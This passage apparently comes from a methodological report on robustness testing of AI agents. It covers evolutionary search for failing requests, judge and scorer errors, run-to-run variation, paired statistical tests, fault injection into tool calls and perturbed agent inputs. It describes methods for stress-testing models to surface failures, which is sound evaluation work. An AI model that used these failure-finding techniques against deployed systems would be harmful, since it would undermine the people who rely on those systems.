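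Evolutionary search works with many requests at once. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applied it to in-car assistants that recommend places to visit. The software describes each request by features such as venue type, cuisine, minimum rating, the driver's politeness and any speech errors, which allow more than 11 million combinations. A language model turns each combination into a sentence, such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4", and the software scores the assistant's response. It then favours the requests with the worst responses, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and repeats the process. Across this task and a separate test of unsafe replies, the method found 2.5 times as many failures on average as existing methods.

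The same researchers report mixed results in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). In two hours with an open-source navigation assistant running on GPT-5, evolutionary search found an average of 209 failures, while random sampling found 56. With BMW's prototype for controlling car functions, guided search found significantly more failures than random sampling for only one of the three models. Guided search also tends to find failures that resemble one another. In equal-sized samples of failures from the open-source navigation assistant, evolutionary search covered 75% of the failure types and random sampling covered 82%. A version of the search that rewards novelty covered 86%, but it found only 116 failures with GPT-5.

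The study's definition of failure was broad enough that a relevant but long-winded answer could count. The search also covered all the requests a driver might make, so a failure might mean only that the assistant is bad at finding cheap Italian bars. Gold teaming tests whether the assistant fails one wording of a request after passing another. The researchers even discarded requests that were too similar to one another, to avoid counting the same failure twice, but two nearly identical requests with different outcomes are the most interesting result for a gold teamer.

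### An experiment with GPT-5.4

Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?*, tested a proposer with feedback against a much newer model. Their benchmark, SWE-FLUX, has 480 questions about what happens when a program runs, such as how many times a loop repeats. The model can read the code but can't run it. The researchers chose 58 questions that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, and a proposer changed the program's inputs in each. Their software ran the changed program to get the new correct answer, so they needed no judge.

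The proposer produced valid variants of 52 of the 58 questions. GPT-5.4 got 30 of the 52 wrong before the proposer received any feedback. For the questions GPT-5.4 still got right, the researchers gave the proposer a summary of how the program's behaviour had changed and let it try again, which raised the number of wrong answers to 33. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43.1% if the six questions without a valid variant count as correct, or to 36.5% without them.

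Most of the variants were new problems, so this is weaker evidence of severe fragility than it seems. With feedback, the correct answer changed in 43 of the 52 cases, so at most 9 of the 33 flips can have come from variants that kept the original answer. The variants that changed the answer are more like a directional test, such as changing "12 days ago" to "45 days ago" in the kettle request, than a rewording.

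The selection of questions may also explain much of the fall. GPT-5.4 answered only 37.7% of the whole benchmark correctly, and the researchers began with questions it had got right. If they had replaced those 58 questions with others of ordinary difficulty, its accuracy would have fallen by a similar amount. The two other models show the same pattern. Gemma-4-31B scored 48.3% on the 58 originals, 24.1% on the variants and 19.2% on the whole benchmark, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 46.6%, 24.1% and 20.6%.

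The rise from 30 flips to 33 also doesn't show that feedback improves a search, because the proposer had extra tries as well as extra information. More tries without feedback might have found three more failures too. Taherkhani and colleagues limit the number of initial proposals and the number of feedback rounds but don't report either limit, so another team can't tell how hard they searched.

### Why the number of tries matters

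If each variant fails independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n variants fails is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For an agent that passes every original and fails 2% of variants, this gives:

| Variants tried per case | Chance of at least one failure | Expected worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 81.7% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

A worst-case score therefore can't be interpreted without the number of tries, and a worse agent can easily score higher than a better one after fewer tries. Under the same assumptions, an agent that fails 5% of variants would score about 60% after ten tries per case, while the better agent would score 36.4% after fifty.

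Real failures are rarely independent. In the typo test, 35.5% of the 1,000 sentences had no failures in 100 tries. If each variant had failed independently 9.9% of the time, almost none would have, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular sentences. In the extreme case, an agent with 98% average success would fail every variant of 2% of its cases and none of the others. Its worst-case score would then also be 98%, however long the tester searched. The average alone doesn't show whether an agent always fails on a few requests or can be made to fail on nearly all of them, which is a good reason to measure the worst case too.

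Random sampling has another advantage when the tester finds no failures. If 50 randomly drawn variants of the kettle request all pass, she can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails fewer than about 6% of the permitted variants, provided its answers do not vary from run to run. She can't calculate such a limit from a guided search, because its tries are not a random sample. If it finds nothing, the agent may be robust or the search may have missed the failures. It therefore makes sense to start with random variants, then use guided search on the cases where the agent passes them all, and to report the permitted changes and number of tries for both.

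### Inputs nobody would send

An obvious objection is that a search selects changes for the damage they do, even if they are unrealistic. It might change a customer's plausible complaint that her kettle "came cracked" to "came split", which hardly anyone would write. The worst case matters in red teaming because an attacker will keep trying until something works, but a customer usually writes once and doesn't want to be refused. Searches can also change the meaning of the original message. When Chen and colleagues had people check variants from three well-known attack methods, they judged fewer than a third of the variants valid.

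Those who favour searching reply that a strange input can reveal places where the agent's behaviour changes, which Willmott calls "sharp edges". An edge found with an odd message may lie close to ordinary messages. The tester can check this by undoing the changes one at a time. If the agent still refuses the refund when she changes "split" back to "cracked", the cause is the word "came", which customers use every day. If only "came split" fails, the failure is an oddity and she can put it near the bottom of the list.

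This answers the objection only if someone checks how often customers would trigger the failures, which the search results don't show. At 100,000 requests a month, a wording that one customer in a million would use turns up about once every ten months. That may still be too often for an agent that advises on medicine doses, but a shop could settle the occasional refund by hand.

A search can also produce natural messages. Cao and colleagues used only fluent paraphrases. Sorokin and colleagues rule out implausible combinations, such as a request for a car repair shop with a particular cuisine, and two experts who reviewed 50 of their generated navigation requests rated 93.5% valid on average. The tester can restrict a search to the kinds of change that appear in the shop's own mail, though she will then miss any edge outside them.

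When the search finds a failing message, the tester should resend both it and the original several times. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time at random, regardless of wording. A search that allows 50 tries per case and stops at the first failure would report a damaging variant in 63.6% of cases, even though none of those wordings caused the failure.

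## The case that much measured fragility comes from the measurement

A flip may have a cause other than the change of wording. The agent may have given the right answer in a form that the scorer did not recognise. It may have made a mistake that it sometimes makes with the original wording too. Or the test software may have broken, so the agent had no fair chance to succeed. Some researchers think that these causes account for much of the fragility that tests report. If they are right, a team that blames the wording change for every flip will waste time repairing an agent that works.

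### Rigid scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on questions from six benchmarks, keeping the questions the same but wording the instructions in twelve ways. Some versions, for example, labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. On five of the benchmarks, the paper compared two ways of scoring. The first applied fixed rules, which for multiple-choice questions meant taking the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, without reading a written reply. In the second, a judge read the model's reply and decided whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

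The choice of scorer greatly affected some results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% under the fixed rules, depending on the instructions. The standard deviation across the twelve versions was 28 percentage points with the fixed rules and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the models was also steadier with the judge. For the four openly available models, the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of harder science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

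These figures don't show how many false flips a gold teaming test would produce, because a gold tester scores what the agent writes, which the multiple-choice rule ignored. The mathematics result is more useful because the fixed rules there scored the written answer. They simplified the algebra and recognised equivalent expressions, and the results were about as steady as the judge's. So a rule can work well if it allows for harmless differences. The shop's tester could ignore capital letters and punctuation when comparing a label with the expected one, so that "Approve." passes.

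### Correct answers and consistent answers

LatticeFlow's robustness score is the share of variants of a question for which a judge finds the agent's reply equivalent to its reply to the original. An agent that is consistently wrong can therefore score well.

Scoring an agent against its own first answer can give a different result from scoring it against the right answer. In the worked example, the refund classifier gave the right label for 443 of the 500 variants, or 88.6%. If each label were compared with the agent's first answer instead, the 437 variants that repeated a correct answer would still count as successes. The 6 variants that the agent got right after failing the original would count as failures, because its answer changed. The other 34 variants of the originals it failed would count as successes if it repeated the same wrong label each time, which would raise the score to 471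 out of 500, or 94.2%.

The first answer is also only one sample of the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses between two labels and picks the right one 90% of the time, whatever the wording. Two of its replies will agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Rewording has no effect on this agent's accuracy, but its expected score of 0.82 would fall short of the 0.9 that LatticeFlow calls "highly robust".

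### Mistakes by judges

Replacing a rigid rule with a judge helps only if the judge is reliable. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested this by altering material whose correct verdict they knew. In one experiment they edited records of agents at work so that the agent either broke the marking rules or satisfied them, and asked four judges for a verdict:

| Judge | Violations missed | Good records failed |
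|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from only 16 records, so the 25% is four mistakes. If these error rates held, though, an agent that behaved correctly 95% of the time would score about 72% with Gemini as the judge and about 91% with Claude.

A judge's random mistakes affect originals and variants alike. Mistakes that depend on style are worse for a gold tester, because a chattier reply could then count as a flip, as it can with exact matching. Dev and colleagues conclude that harmless layout changes, such as extra blank lines, cause judges to make more mistakes than paraphrases do, but their figures leave room for doubt. When the judges marked student essays from 1 to 6, they gave the expected mark to 37.5% of exact copies and to between 35% and 52.5% of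 essays with altered layouts, depending on the kind of change. The layout may therefore not have caused the mistakes. On a benchmark of harmful content, the judges did better with exact copies (68%) than with altered layouts (50% to 62%), but each test had only about ten replies.

The pass mark for a numerical score is another source of error. In *WorkflowPerturb*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied scorers for agents that write workflows (step-by-step plans for jobs such as handling a customer's complaint). They made 44,757 altered versions of 4,973 reference workflows by deleting, merging or rewording steps. One common score measures how many steps and links two workflows share. Rewording should leave this score at 1, but it fell for 59% of the workflows with half their steps reworded, mostly because the scorer failed to match steps that were still there.

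The researchers suggest raising an alert when this score drops below 0.75. That would produce a false alarm for 21.5% of the workflows with half their steps reworded and miss 41.6% of those with 30% of their steps deleted. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Rewording had much less effect on the scores from a judge based on GPT-4o, which averaged 0.98 or 0.99 however many steps had changed. But that judge's average scores were almost the same for workflows missing 30% of their steps (0.36) and those missing half (0.32).

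Even a good judge can fail if the software gives it the wrong material. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a program that turned records of 30 agent runs into text for a judge. The program copied the agent's messages but left out its tool calls. Agents often act without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank, even though the files passed all the automatic checks.

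Omitting the tool calls created a finding that largely disappeared when the researchers restored them. Xia and colleagues were testing whether a judge is more likely to call a step a mistake when it is shown what happened next. For a judge based on Claude Opus 5, showing the rest of the run added 15 error flags on steps that were wrong and 2 on steps that were right, a difference of 13. With the tool calls restored, the difference was 2. Four other judges had the option of answering that they couldn't decide, but they called between 7 and 22 of the 27 correct blank steps mistakes. The researchers chose this program because they had already found the fault, so the study doesn't show how common such faults are. A tester can look for them with little effort by reading a few of the texts that her judge receives.

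The software must also read the judge's verdict correctly. The audit of judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore covers how the software handles verdicts it can't interpret. If the software counts an unreadable verdict as a failure, a misplaced bracket in the judge's output can produce a flip.

### The same message twice

Because of run-to-run variation, an agent can pass a case once and fail it the next time with the same wording. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each case, independently on each run. It will pass about 90 of 100 cases the first time. If the tester sends those 90 again unchanged, about 9 will fail. A tester who had added typos before the second run would have seen about 9 failures even if the typos had no effect, and would probably have blamed the typos.

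The clean success rate doesn't determine the size of this effect. If case i passes with probability pᵢ, the expected share of passed cases that fail on a plain rerun is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by the sum of pᵢ. This is 10% for the agent just described. An agent that always passes 90 of the cases and always fails the other 10 has the same clean success rate, but none of its passed cases will fail on a rerun. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this difference with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between cases. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

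Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation in agents that repair software. They tested three models, each with two sets of tools and two settings for randomness, and ran every combination ten times on the same 500 tasks. Automated tests, not a judge, decided whether a repair worked. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, which is at least as large as many published improvements.

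Even with the temperature set to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next word every time, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to small differences in how computers carry out and group the calculations, and to the agent's environment. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies.

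Their results also show that an all-variants success rate can badly mislead. An agent based on the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average run, but would solve only 49.1% on every one of five unchanged runs. A gold tester who called the first run "original" and the next four "variants" would conclude that rewording made the agent fail 23% of the tasks it could do, even though she had reworded nothing. For a weaker agent based on DeepSWE-preview, the two rates were 34.4% and 15.5%, so she would put the share at 55%.

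The obvious control is to rerun the original inputs as many times as the variants. In the worked example, the refund classifier failed 23 of 460 variants of the messages it had passed. Suppose the team sends each of those 92 messages another five times, unchanged, and the agent fails 14 of the 460 replies, or 3%. Then wording probably caused only about 9 of the 23 variant failures. The 2 failures from typos and the 2 from reordering are close to the 3 expected by chance in 92 tries. The 12 from extra context are far more than that, so the team should still start with those.

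Smaller effects take more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of one point about 36. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For a large effect, a few runs may be enough. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), three runs of the same agent gave different scores, but in each run it did best on the easy tasks and much worse on the medium and hard ones.

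### Counting changes in both directions

A tester can allow for much of this noise by comparing each case with its own variant and counting improvements as well as failures. Suppose she tests 200 cases, with one variant of each:

| | Variant passes | Variant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 170 | 14 |
| Original fails | 6 | 10 |

The agent's success rate falls from 92% to 88%. Fourteen cases go from pass to fail, which would look fairly serious if listed alone, but 6 others go from fail to pass.

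McNemar's test measures how likely chance is to produce a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 6. It leaves out the 180 cases whose result stayed the same. If the change of wording made no difference, each of the other 20 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 5.8%. Doubling this to allow for an equally large improvement gives a p-value of about 0.12. That is above the conventional limit of 0.05, so the tester can't rule out chance.

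She can't rule out a real effect either, because a 95% interval for the drop runs from slightly below zero to about eight points. If she tested 800 cases and got the same proportions (56 failures against 24 improvements), the p-value would be below 0.001.

The comparison has to include the cases that the agent originally failed. A test that starts only with passed cases, as the experiment with GPT-5.4 did, can record failures but no improvements, so random variation will always look like harm. McNemar's test would miss a perturbation that broke ten cases and fixed ten others, even if rerunning the original inputs changed only two results, so the tester needs those reruns as well.

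### Related variants and chance findings

Testing five variants of each of 40 cases gives less evidence than testing one variant of each of 200 cases. If the agent misunderstands a particular request, it may fail all five variants for the same reason, so the 14 failures in the table could come from three requests. With m variants per case and a correlation of ρ between their results, n variants give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 500 variants in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 167.

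One solution is to treat all the variants of a case as a block. Xia and colleagues had a similar problem, because their 30 runs came from only 22 user requests. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew requests at random, included all the runs from each one, and recalculated the result. A gold tester can do the same with her known cases.

Testing many kinds of perturbation can also produce false discoveries. If a team tests 20 perturbations that have no effect and accepts any p-value below 0.05, it has up to a 64% chance of at least one false discovery (1 − 0.95²⁰). It can require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 instead, but this makes real effects harder to find. It would be more practical to pick out the worst few perturbations in the first round and retest them on new cases. The measured effect will usually be smaller in the retest, because the worst result of 20 is probably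 due in part to chance.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against the reverse mistake, choosing an agent's best run after seeing the results. It also describes a comparison in which one set-up led another by 0.054. A single task contributed an advantage of 0.300, and nobody had repeated the runs to check whether that advantage would recur.

### The joint testing exercise

Government testers have encountered most of these problems in practice. An international network of AI safety institutes and other public bodies has held three joint testing exercises to improve its methods. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, says the first two showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The third, which tested agents, gave more mixed results.

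In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the network ran two models on two sets of cybersecurity puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and changed one setting at a time. A statistical model that combined all the runs found no significant effect from changing the agent's instructions or removing a tool. A higher temperature lowered one model's performance but not the other's, although the full report and the summary differ on which. Simple averages would have suggested that the instructions mattered more. On the easier set, one model's success rate was 67.5% with the usual instructions and about 62% with each of two alternatives. UK AISI acknowledges that the exercise had limited statistical power, so some of these effects may be real.

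One model was inconsistent on 39 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, solving each on some attempts and failing it on others. The other model was inconsistent on 45. A tester who made one attempt before a change and one after it would have seen many results flip, even if the change had no effect.

Faults in the test software may also have lowered the scores. The investigators found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called encrypt.txt when the file was called encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. But a plausible fault in the set-up is not always the cause. One model ran out of its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, which suggested that the allowance was too small, but it solved almost no more puzzles when the testers doubled the allowance.

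In another part of the exercise, two judges assessed whether agents had handled fraud and sensitive information safely. On average, they disagreed with human assessors in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the human assessors. This counts against the view that measurement exaggerates fragility, because a lenient judge misses failures.

### The fragility that remains

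Some fragility remains after careful scoring, even in the study that argues most strongly that much measured fragility is an artefact. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers present this as evidence of stability, but even with human marking, the model was right under some versions and wrong under others for the remaining 27% of questions, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond.

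Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both findings can be true. Its average accuracy hardly moved when a judge did the scoring, but people who checked a sample of questions found that its answers changed between right and wrong on 14% of them. The gains and losses largely cancelled out. The stable average is therefore more reassuring to someone comparing models than to a customer whose refund depends on one answer.

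The 27% is an imperfect measure of sensitivity to wording. The researchers always had the models choose the most probable next word, but the coding experiments showed that this doesn't remove all random variation, and twelve tries give it many chances to appear. The researchers also changed the instructions, which a developer usually writes, and not the user's question.

The typo test result for RoBERTa-base is harder to attribute to measurement. The model failed at least one lightly misspelt version of most sentences. A poor judge can't account for this, because the model chooses one of two labels and the scorer has no phrasing to misread. Nor can run-to-run variation, because a classifier of this kind normally gives the same label every time it receives the same sentence. Some of the misspelt versions may have become unreadable, however.

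Run-to-run variation is also a fault. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. A shop using an agent this inconsistent would have a problem even if customers' spelling had no effect on its decisions. Training the agent to handle typos would not help, but having it make each decision several times and taking the majority answer might.

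## The case for varying tools and surroundings as well as the request

Most of the perturbations described so far change the user's message, but an agent with tools also acts on other inputs. Before the shop's agent can refund the cracked kettle, it reads the refund policy, a description of each tool it may call, the results those tools return, and perhaps notes from an earlier conversation. Each of these is an input channel, a route by which information reaches the agent, and any of them can change or go wrong while the customer's wording stays the same. Some researchers therefore think that a test which only rewords requests will miss many important failures.

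### How a small error spreads

Suppose a customer writes on 15 June about a kettle she bought on 3 June. When the agent looks up her order, the order system gives the date as 03/06/2026. Before a recent update, it would have given 2026-06-03. The agent reads the new format in the American way, as 6 March, and passes that date to a second tool, which checks claims against a thirty-day limit. The second tool correctly calculates that 101 days have passed since 6 March, so the agent closes the claim and sends the customer a refusal.

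The agent made only one mistake, and nothing produced an error message. It could have noticed the contradiction only by comparing the date with the customer's statement that she had bought the kettle 12 days ago. A tester who had sent the agent a hundred rewordings of her message before the update would have had no warning of this failure.

Errors of this kind can also affect many customers at once, whereas a typo affects only the person who makes it. The new date format could mislead the agent about purchases made on the 132 days of the year when swapping the day and month gives a different valid date.

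Long jobs give errors more chances to arise and spread. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it will complete the job correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Agents do repair some mistakes, so their success rate also depends on how often they notice them.

### Which inputs cause which errors

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the middle step of the kettle example in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*. In this step, the agent fills in the parameters of a tool call, such as the purchase date. They read records of one model at work and found five kinds of error: leaving out a required parameter, adding one nobody had asked for, inventing a parameter name, giving a value that departed from the user's task, and giving a value of the wrong type or format.

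The researchers then collected 600 correct runs from each of four models and changed one input at a time. They had six ways of changing the tool's description, four of changing the request and five of changing the tool's results. They compared the parameters in each new run with those in the correct one. This table shows how often the new values departed from the user's task:

| Change | Runs that departed from the task, lowest to highest model |
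|---|---|
| Request: first or last parameter removed | 41.7% to 58.8% |
| Tool description: wrong data type | 14.2% to 49.0% |
| Request: parameters replaced by complicated descriptions | 17.0% to 28.2% |
| Tool description: text taken from an unrelated tool | 11.7% to 27.8% |
| Request: similar but irrelevant details added | 4.2% to 20.7% |
| Tool results: names or formats changed, all five ways | 0.7% to 20.3% |

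When the tool's description gave a wrong data type, the models used the wrong type or format in 20.5% to 24.0% of runs. No other change caused this error in more than 7.3% of runs. For three of the four models, deleting the descriptions of required parameters was the change most likely to make the model leave a parameter out. The models invented parameter names in less than 4% of runs whatever the researchers changed, so Xiong and colleagues attribute this error mainly to the models themselves.

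The top row of the table is weak evidence about wording, because removing a parameter takes away information the agent needs. If a customer never gives her order number, the agent should ask for it. The models often made up a value instead, though the study covered only single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message. A fairer comparison is between the wrong data type and changes that kept the information in the request. The wrong data type did more damage than those changes for three of the four models.

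Some of the failures were probably not due to the changes. GPT-3.5-Turbo's departure rate was between 18% and 22% for ten of the fifteen changes, although these ranged from reordering the tool's documentation to renaming fields in its results. Such different changes are unlikely to do equal damage. Run-to-run variation could explain the similar rates if the model departs from its own earlier answer about a fifth of the time even when nothing changes, but the main results include no reruns with unchanged inputs to check this. ToolLLaMA-v2 was much steadier, departing from the task in at most 3.7% of runs when the tool's results changed. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

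More than half of the failed runs contained several kinds of error. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that one error leads to another, though a single bad input could also cause several errors at once.

### Combining rewording, faults and repeated runs

An agent that handles a rambling message or a slow tool on its own may still fail when both occur. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) proposes measuring success under three conditions together.

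The first is the number of runs, k. The agent passes a task only if it succeeds on all k runs, so an inconsistent agent scores lower as k rises.

The perturbation level, ε, measures how heavily the tester has reworded the task. Each kind of change is a metamorphic relation with a weight, and ε is the sum of the weights of the changes applied:

ε = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight of change i, and aᵢ is 1 if the tester applies that change and 0 otherwise. Gupta doesn't list the weights, but does say that in the experiments ε = 0.1 meant synonyms, different date formats and reordered conditions, and ε = 0.2 added irrelevant details, paraphrases and users who correct themselves.

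The fault intensity, λ, is roughly the chance that a tool call goes wrong. At λ = 0.2, the software is set to introduce a fault in 17.5% of calls. Of these faults, 25% are timeouts, in which the tool takes too long to reply, and 25% are rate limits, in which the tool rejects a call because it has received too many. The rest are incomplete replies (20%), changed data formats (15%) and out-of-date information (15%).

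The combined measure, R(k, ε, λ), is the chance that the agent succeeds on all k runs, averaged over the tasks. To estimate R(2, 0.2, 0.2), for example, a tester rewords each task at level ε = 0.2, runs it twice with faults at level λ = 0.2, and calculates the share of tasks on which both runs succeed. A program checks the final state of the system, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat, so the agent can take different steps and still pass.

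Gupta tested two models on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. As ε rose from 0 to 0.2, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 95.0% to 88.8% for GPT-4o. The drop was steepest at ε = 0.1. With rewording and faults together, Gemini succeeded on both of two runs 84.0% of the time.

Faults did about as much damage as rewording. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowered success by 7.5% for ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, and by 10% for Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures. The review step doesn't seem to have helped with faults, since ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52.

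The experiment was small, so Gemini's 8.8-point drop is just 14 more failures in 160 runs. When Gupta introduced one type of fault at a time, success ranged from 93.8% with rate limits to 98.8% with timeouts, a difference of four runs in 80. The agents did better with timeouts than they had on the original tasks, which must be partly luck. Gupta also claims that ordinary single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the largest measured drop, from 96.9% to 84.0%, is only 13 points.

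### How testers inject faults

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for a tester to wait for them. Software engineers have long caused such faults deliberately, which they call chaos engineering when they do it to live systems.

One method, used in *AgentCheck* (2026), is to route every tool call through a program that records the call and can alter the reply before it reaches the agent. The shop's tester could use it to delete the purchase date from the result of a successful order look-up without changing the order system.

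Testers can also alter the language model's replies. An agent usually decides on its next step by sending a web request to a model and reading the reply. *AgentChaos*, an open-source program from IntelligentDDS, wraps the code that handles these requests, so it can interfere with the replies without changing the agent's own code. The tester switches a fault on, runs the agent and switches the fault off. AgentChaos comes with 65 fault settings, which its developers tried on five agent systems and four models.

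AgentChaos reports in its own summary that faults lowered success by up to about 50 points. Empty or truncated replies did more damage than the most severe faults because the agents passed them on to later steps without warning. Attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3% of the time. These results cover only damage to the model's replies, so an agent might respond differently to a faulty order system.

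Both methods require someone to decide which faults are realistic. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 public software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It also varies how long the faults last, since a tool that is down for a second needs a different response from one that is down all day. But people report some kinds of fault more often than others, so the paper recommends treating the results as a stress test, not a certificate. A shop would do better to use its own error logs.

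### Four inputs and three kinds of corruption

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, compared the input channels on much newer models. They changed the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool contract, which tells the agent what its tools are called and how to use them. In each case they removed information, added irrelevant information or made some of it incorrect. Applied to the kettle claim, the twelve combinations might look like this:

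| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No order number | An old question about a toaster | A misspelt product name |
| Procedures | No instruction to look up the order | Last year's policy beside the current one | Steps in the wrong order |
| Earlier context | No record of the agreed refund method | Notes from an unrelated complaint | The kettle recorded as a toaster |
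| Tool contract | The purchase-date field left out | A second refund tool that doesn't exist | The refund tool's name misspelt |

A language model chose and wrote each change. A second model checked that only one input had changed, that the goal was the same, and that the agent could still complete the task. When a change removed essential information, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

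The researchers tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks in ordinary software applications, which the agent either completes or doesn't. These are some of the scores:

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, changed | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, changed |
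|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

The average model lost 22% of its original score on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon. Each original score comes from one attempt at 25 tasks, so one task is worth four points on Toolathlon, and small differences between models mean little. But all ten models scored lower on both benchmarks, which would be very unlikely if the changes had no effect.

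A model's general ability did not reliably predict its robustness. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but with only ten models the relationship was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best original score on APEX-Agents and lost nearly half of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 4%, although the two models are one point apart on a widely used index.

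Xu and colleagues compared the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks and found that the most damaging input to change depended on the work. On APEX-Agents, changes to procedures did the most damage, and irrelevant additions were the worst kind of corruption. On Toolathlon, changes to the request did the most damage, mostly because of requests with missing information. The Toolathlon result therefore shows that agents do badly when users leave things out, even if the agents can ask, but not that phrasing matters more than tools.

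An agent that still succeeds after the changes may use more tokens, the units of text by which companies usually charge for language models. Hunyuan-3-High, the one model measured for this, used 73% more tokens on average in its successful runs after the changes, and it completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. The median token count of a successful run barely changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. Successful runs used the most tokens when tool contracts were incorrect.

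Giving this model a false description of a tool lowered its score by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. A false description produces no error message, which would explain the difference, but the tests included very few tasks. The drops correspond to a net loss of about four tasks in 19, one in 19 and one in 23, respectively.

### How often agents notice

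To see whether agents noticed the altered inputs, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after completing the original. In 27, the agent never said that any value or answer might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it identified a problem and gave up. It did not suggest in any of the 30 runs that an input had been altered. In 13 of them, its first visible mistake was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps.

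One task asked how much value a takeover would create for the buyer. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, and the buyer valued the target at 4.5 times the target's earnings of $466 million, so the correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The notes from an earlier conversation no longer included the 17.1, but it appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the target's earnings and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, which is the purchase price. The request had mentioned the buyer's multiples, but the agent dismissed the mention as irrelevant.

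The researchers read only failed runs, so the sample leaves out any run in which the agent noticed a problem and solved it. The 27 out of 30 is therefore not the rate at which agents overlook bad inputs. The sample also has only ten failures from APEX-Agents, far too few to explain the model's fall from 88.0 to 47.0 over 300 runs. Partial credit may account for much of the rest of the drop. The sample does show that failures like the one in the kettle example occur in current models.

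### Evidence that wording matters more

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench and 165 research tasks from GAIA. For each model and each type of change, they divided the success rate after the change by the rate before it and capped the result at 1. The types of change were paraphrased requests, changes in the format of data and tools, and tool faults.

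Most models scored close to 1 for format changes and faults. Their scores for paraphrased requests varied much more, and the newest models did modestly better. The researchers call this counterintuitive because the models handled technical failures but not superficial changes in wording.

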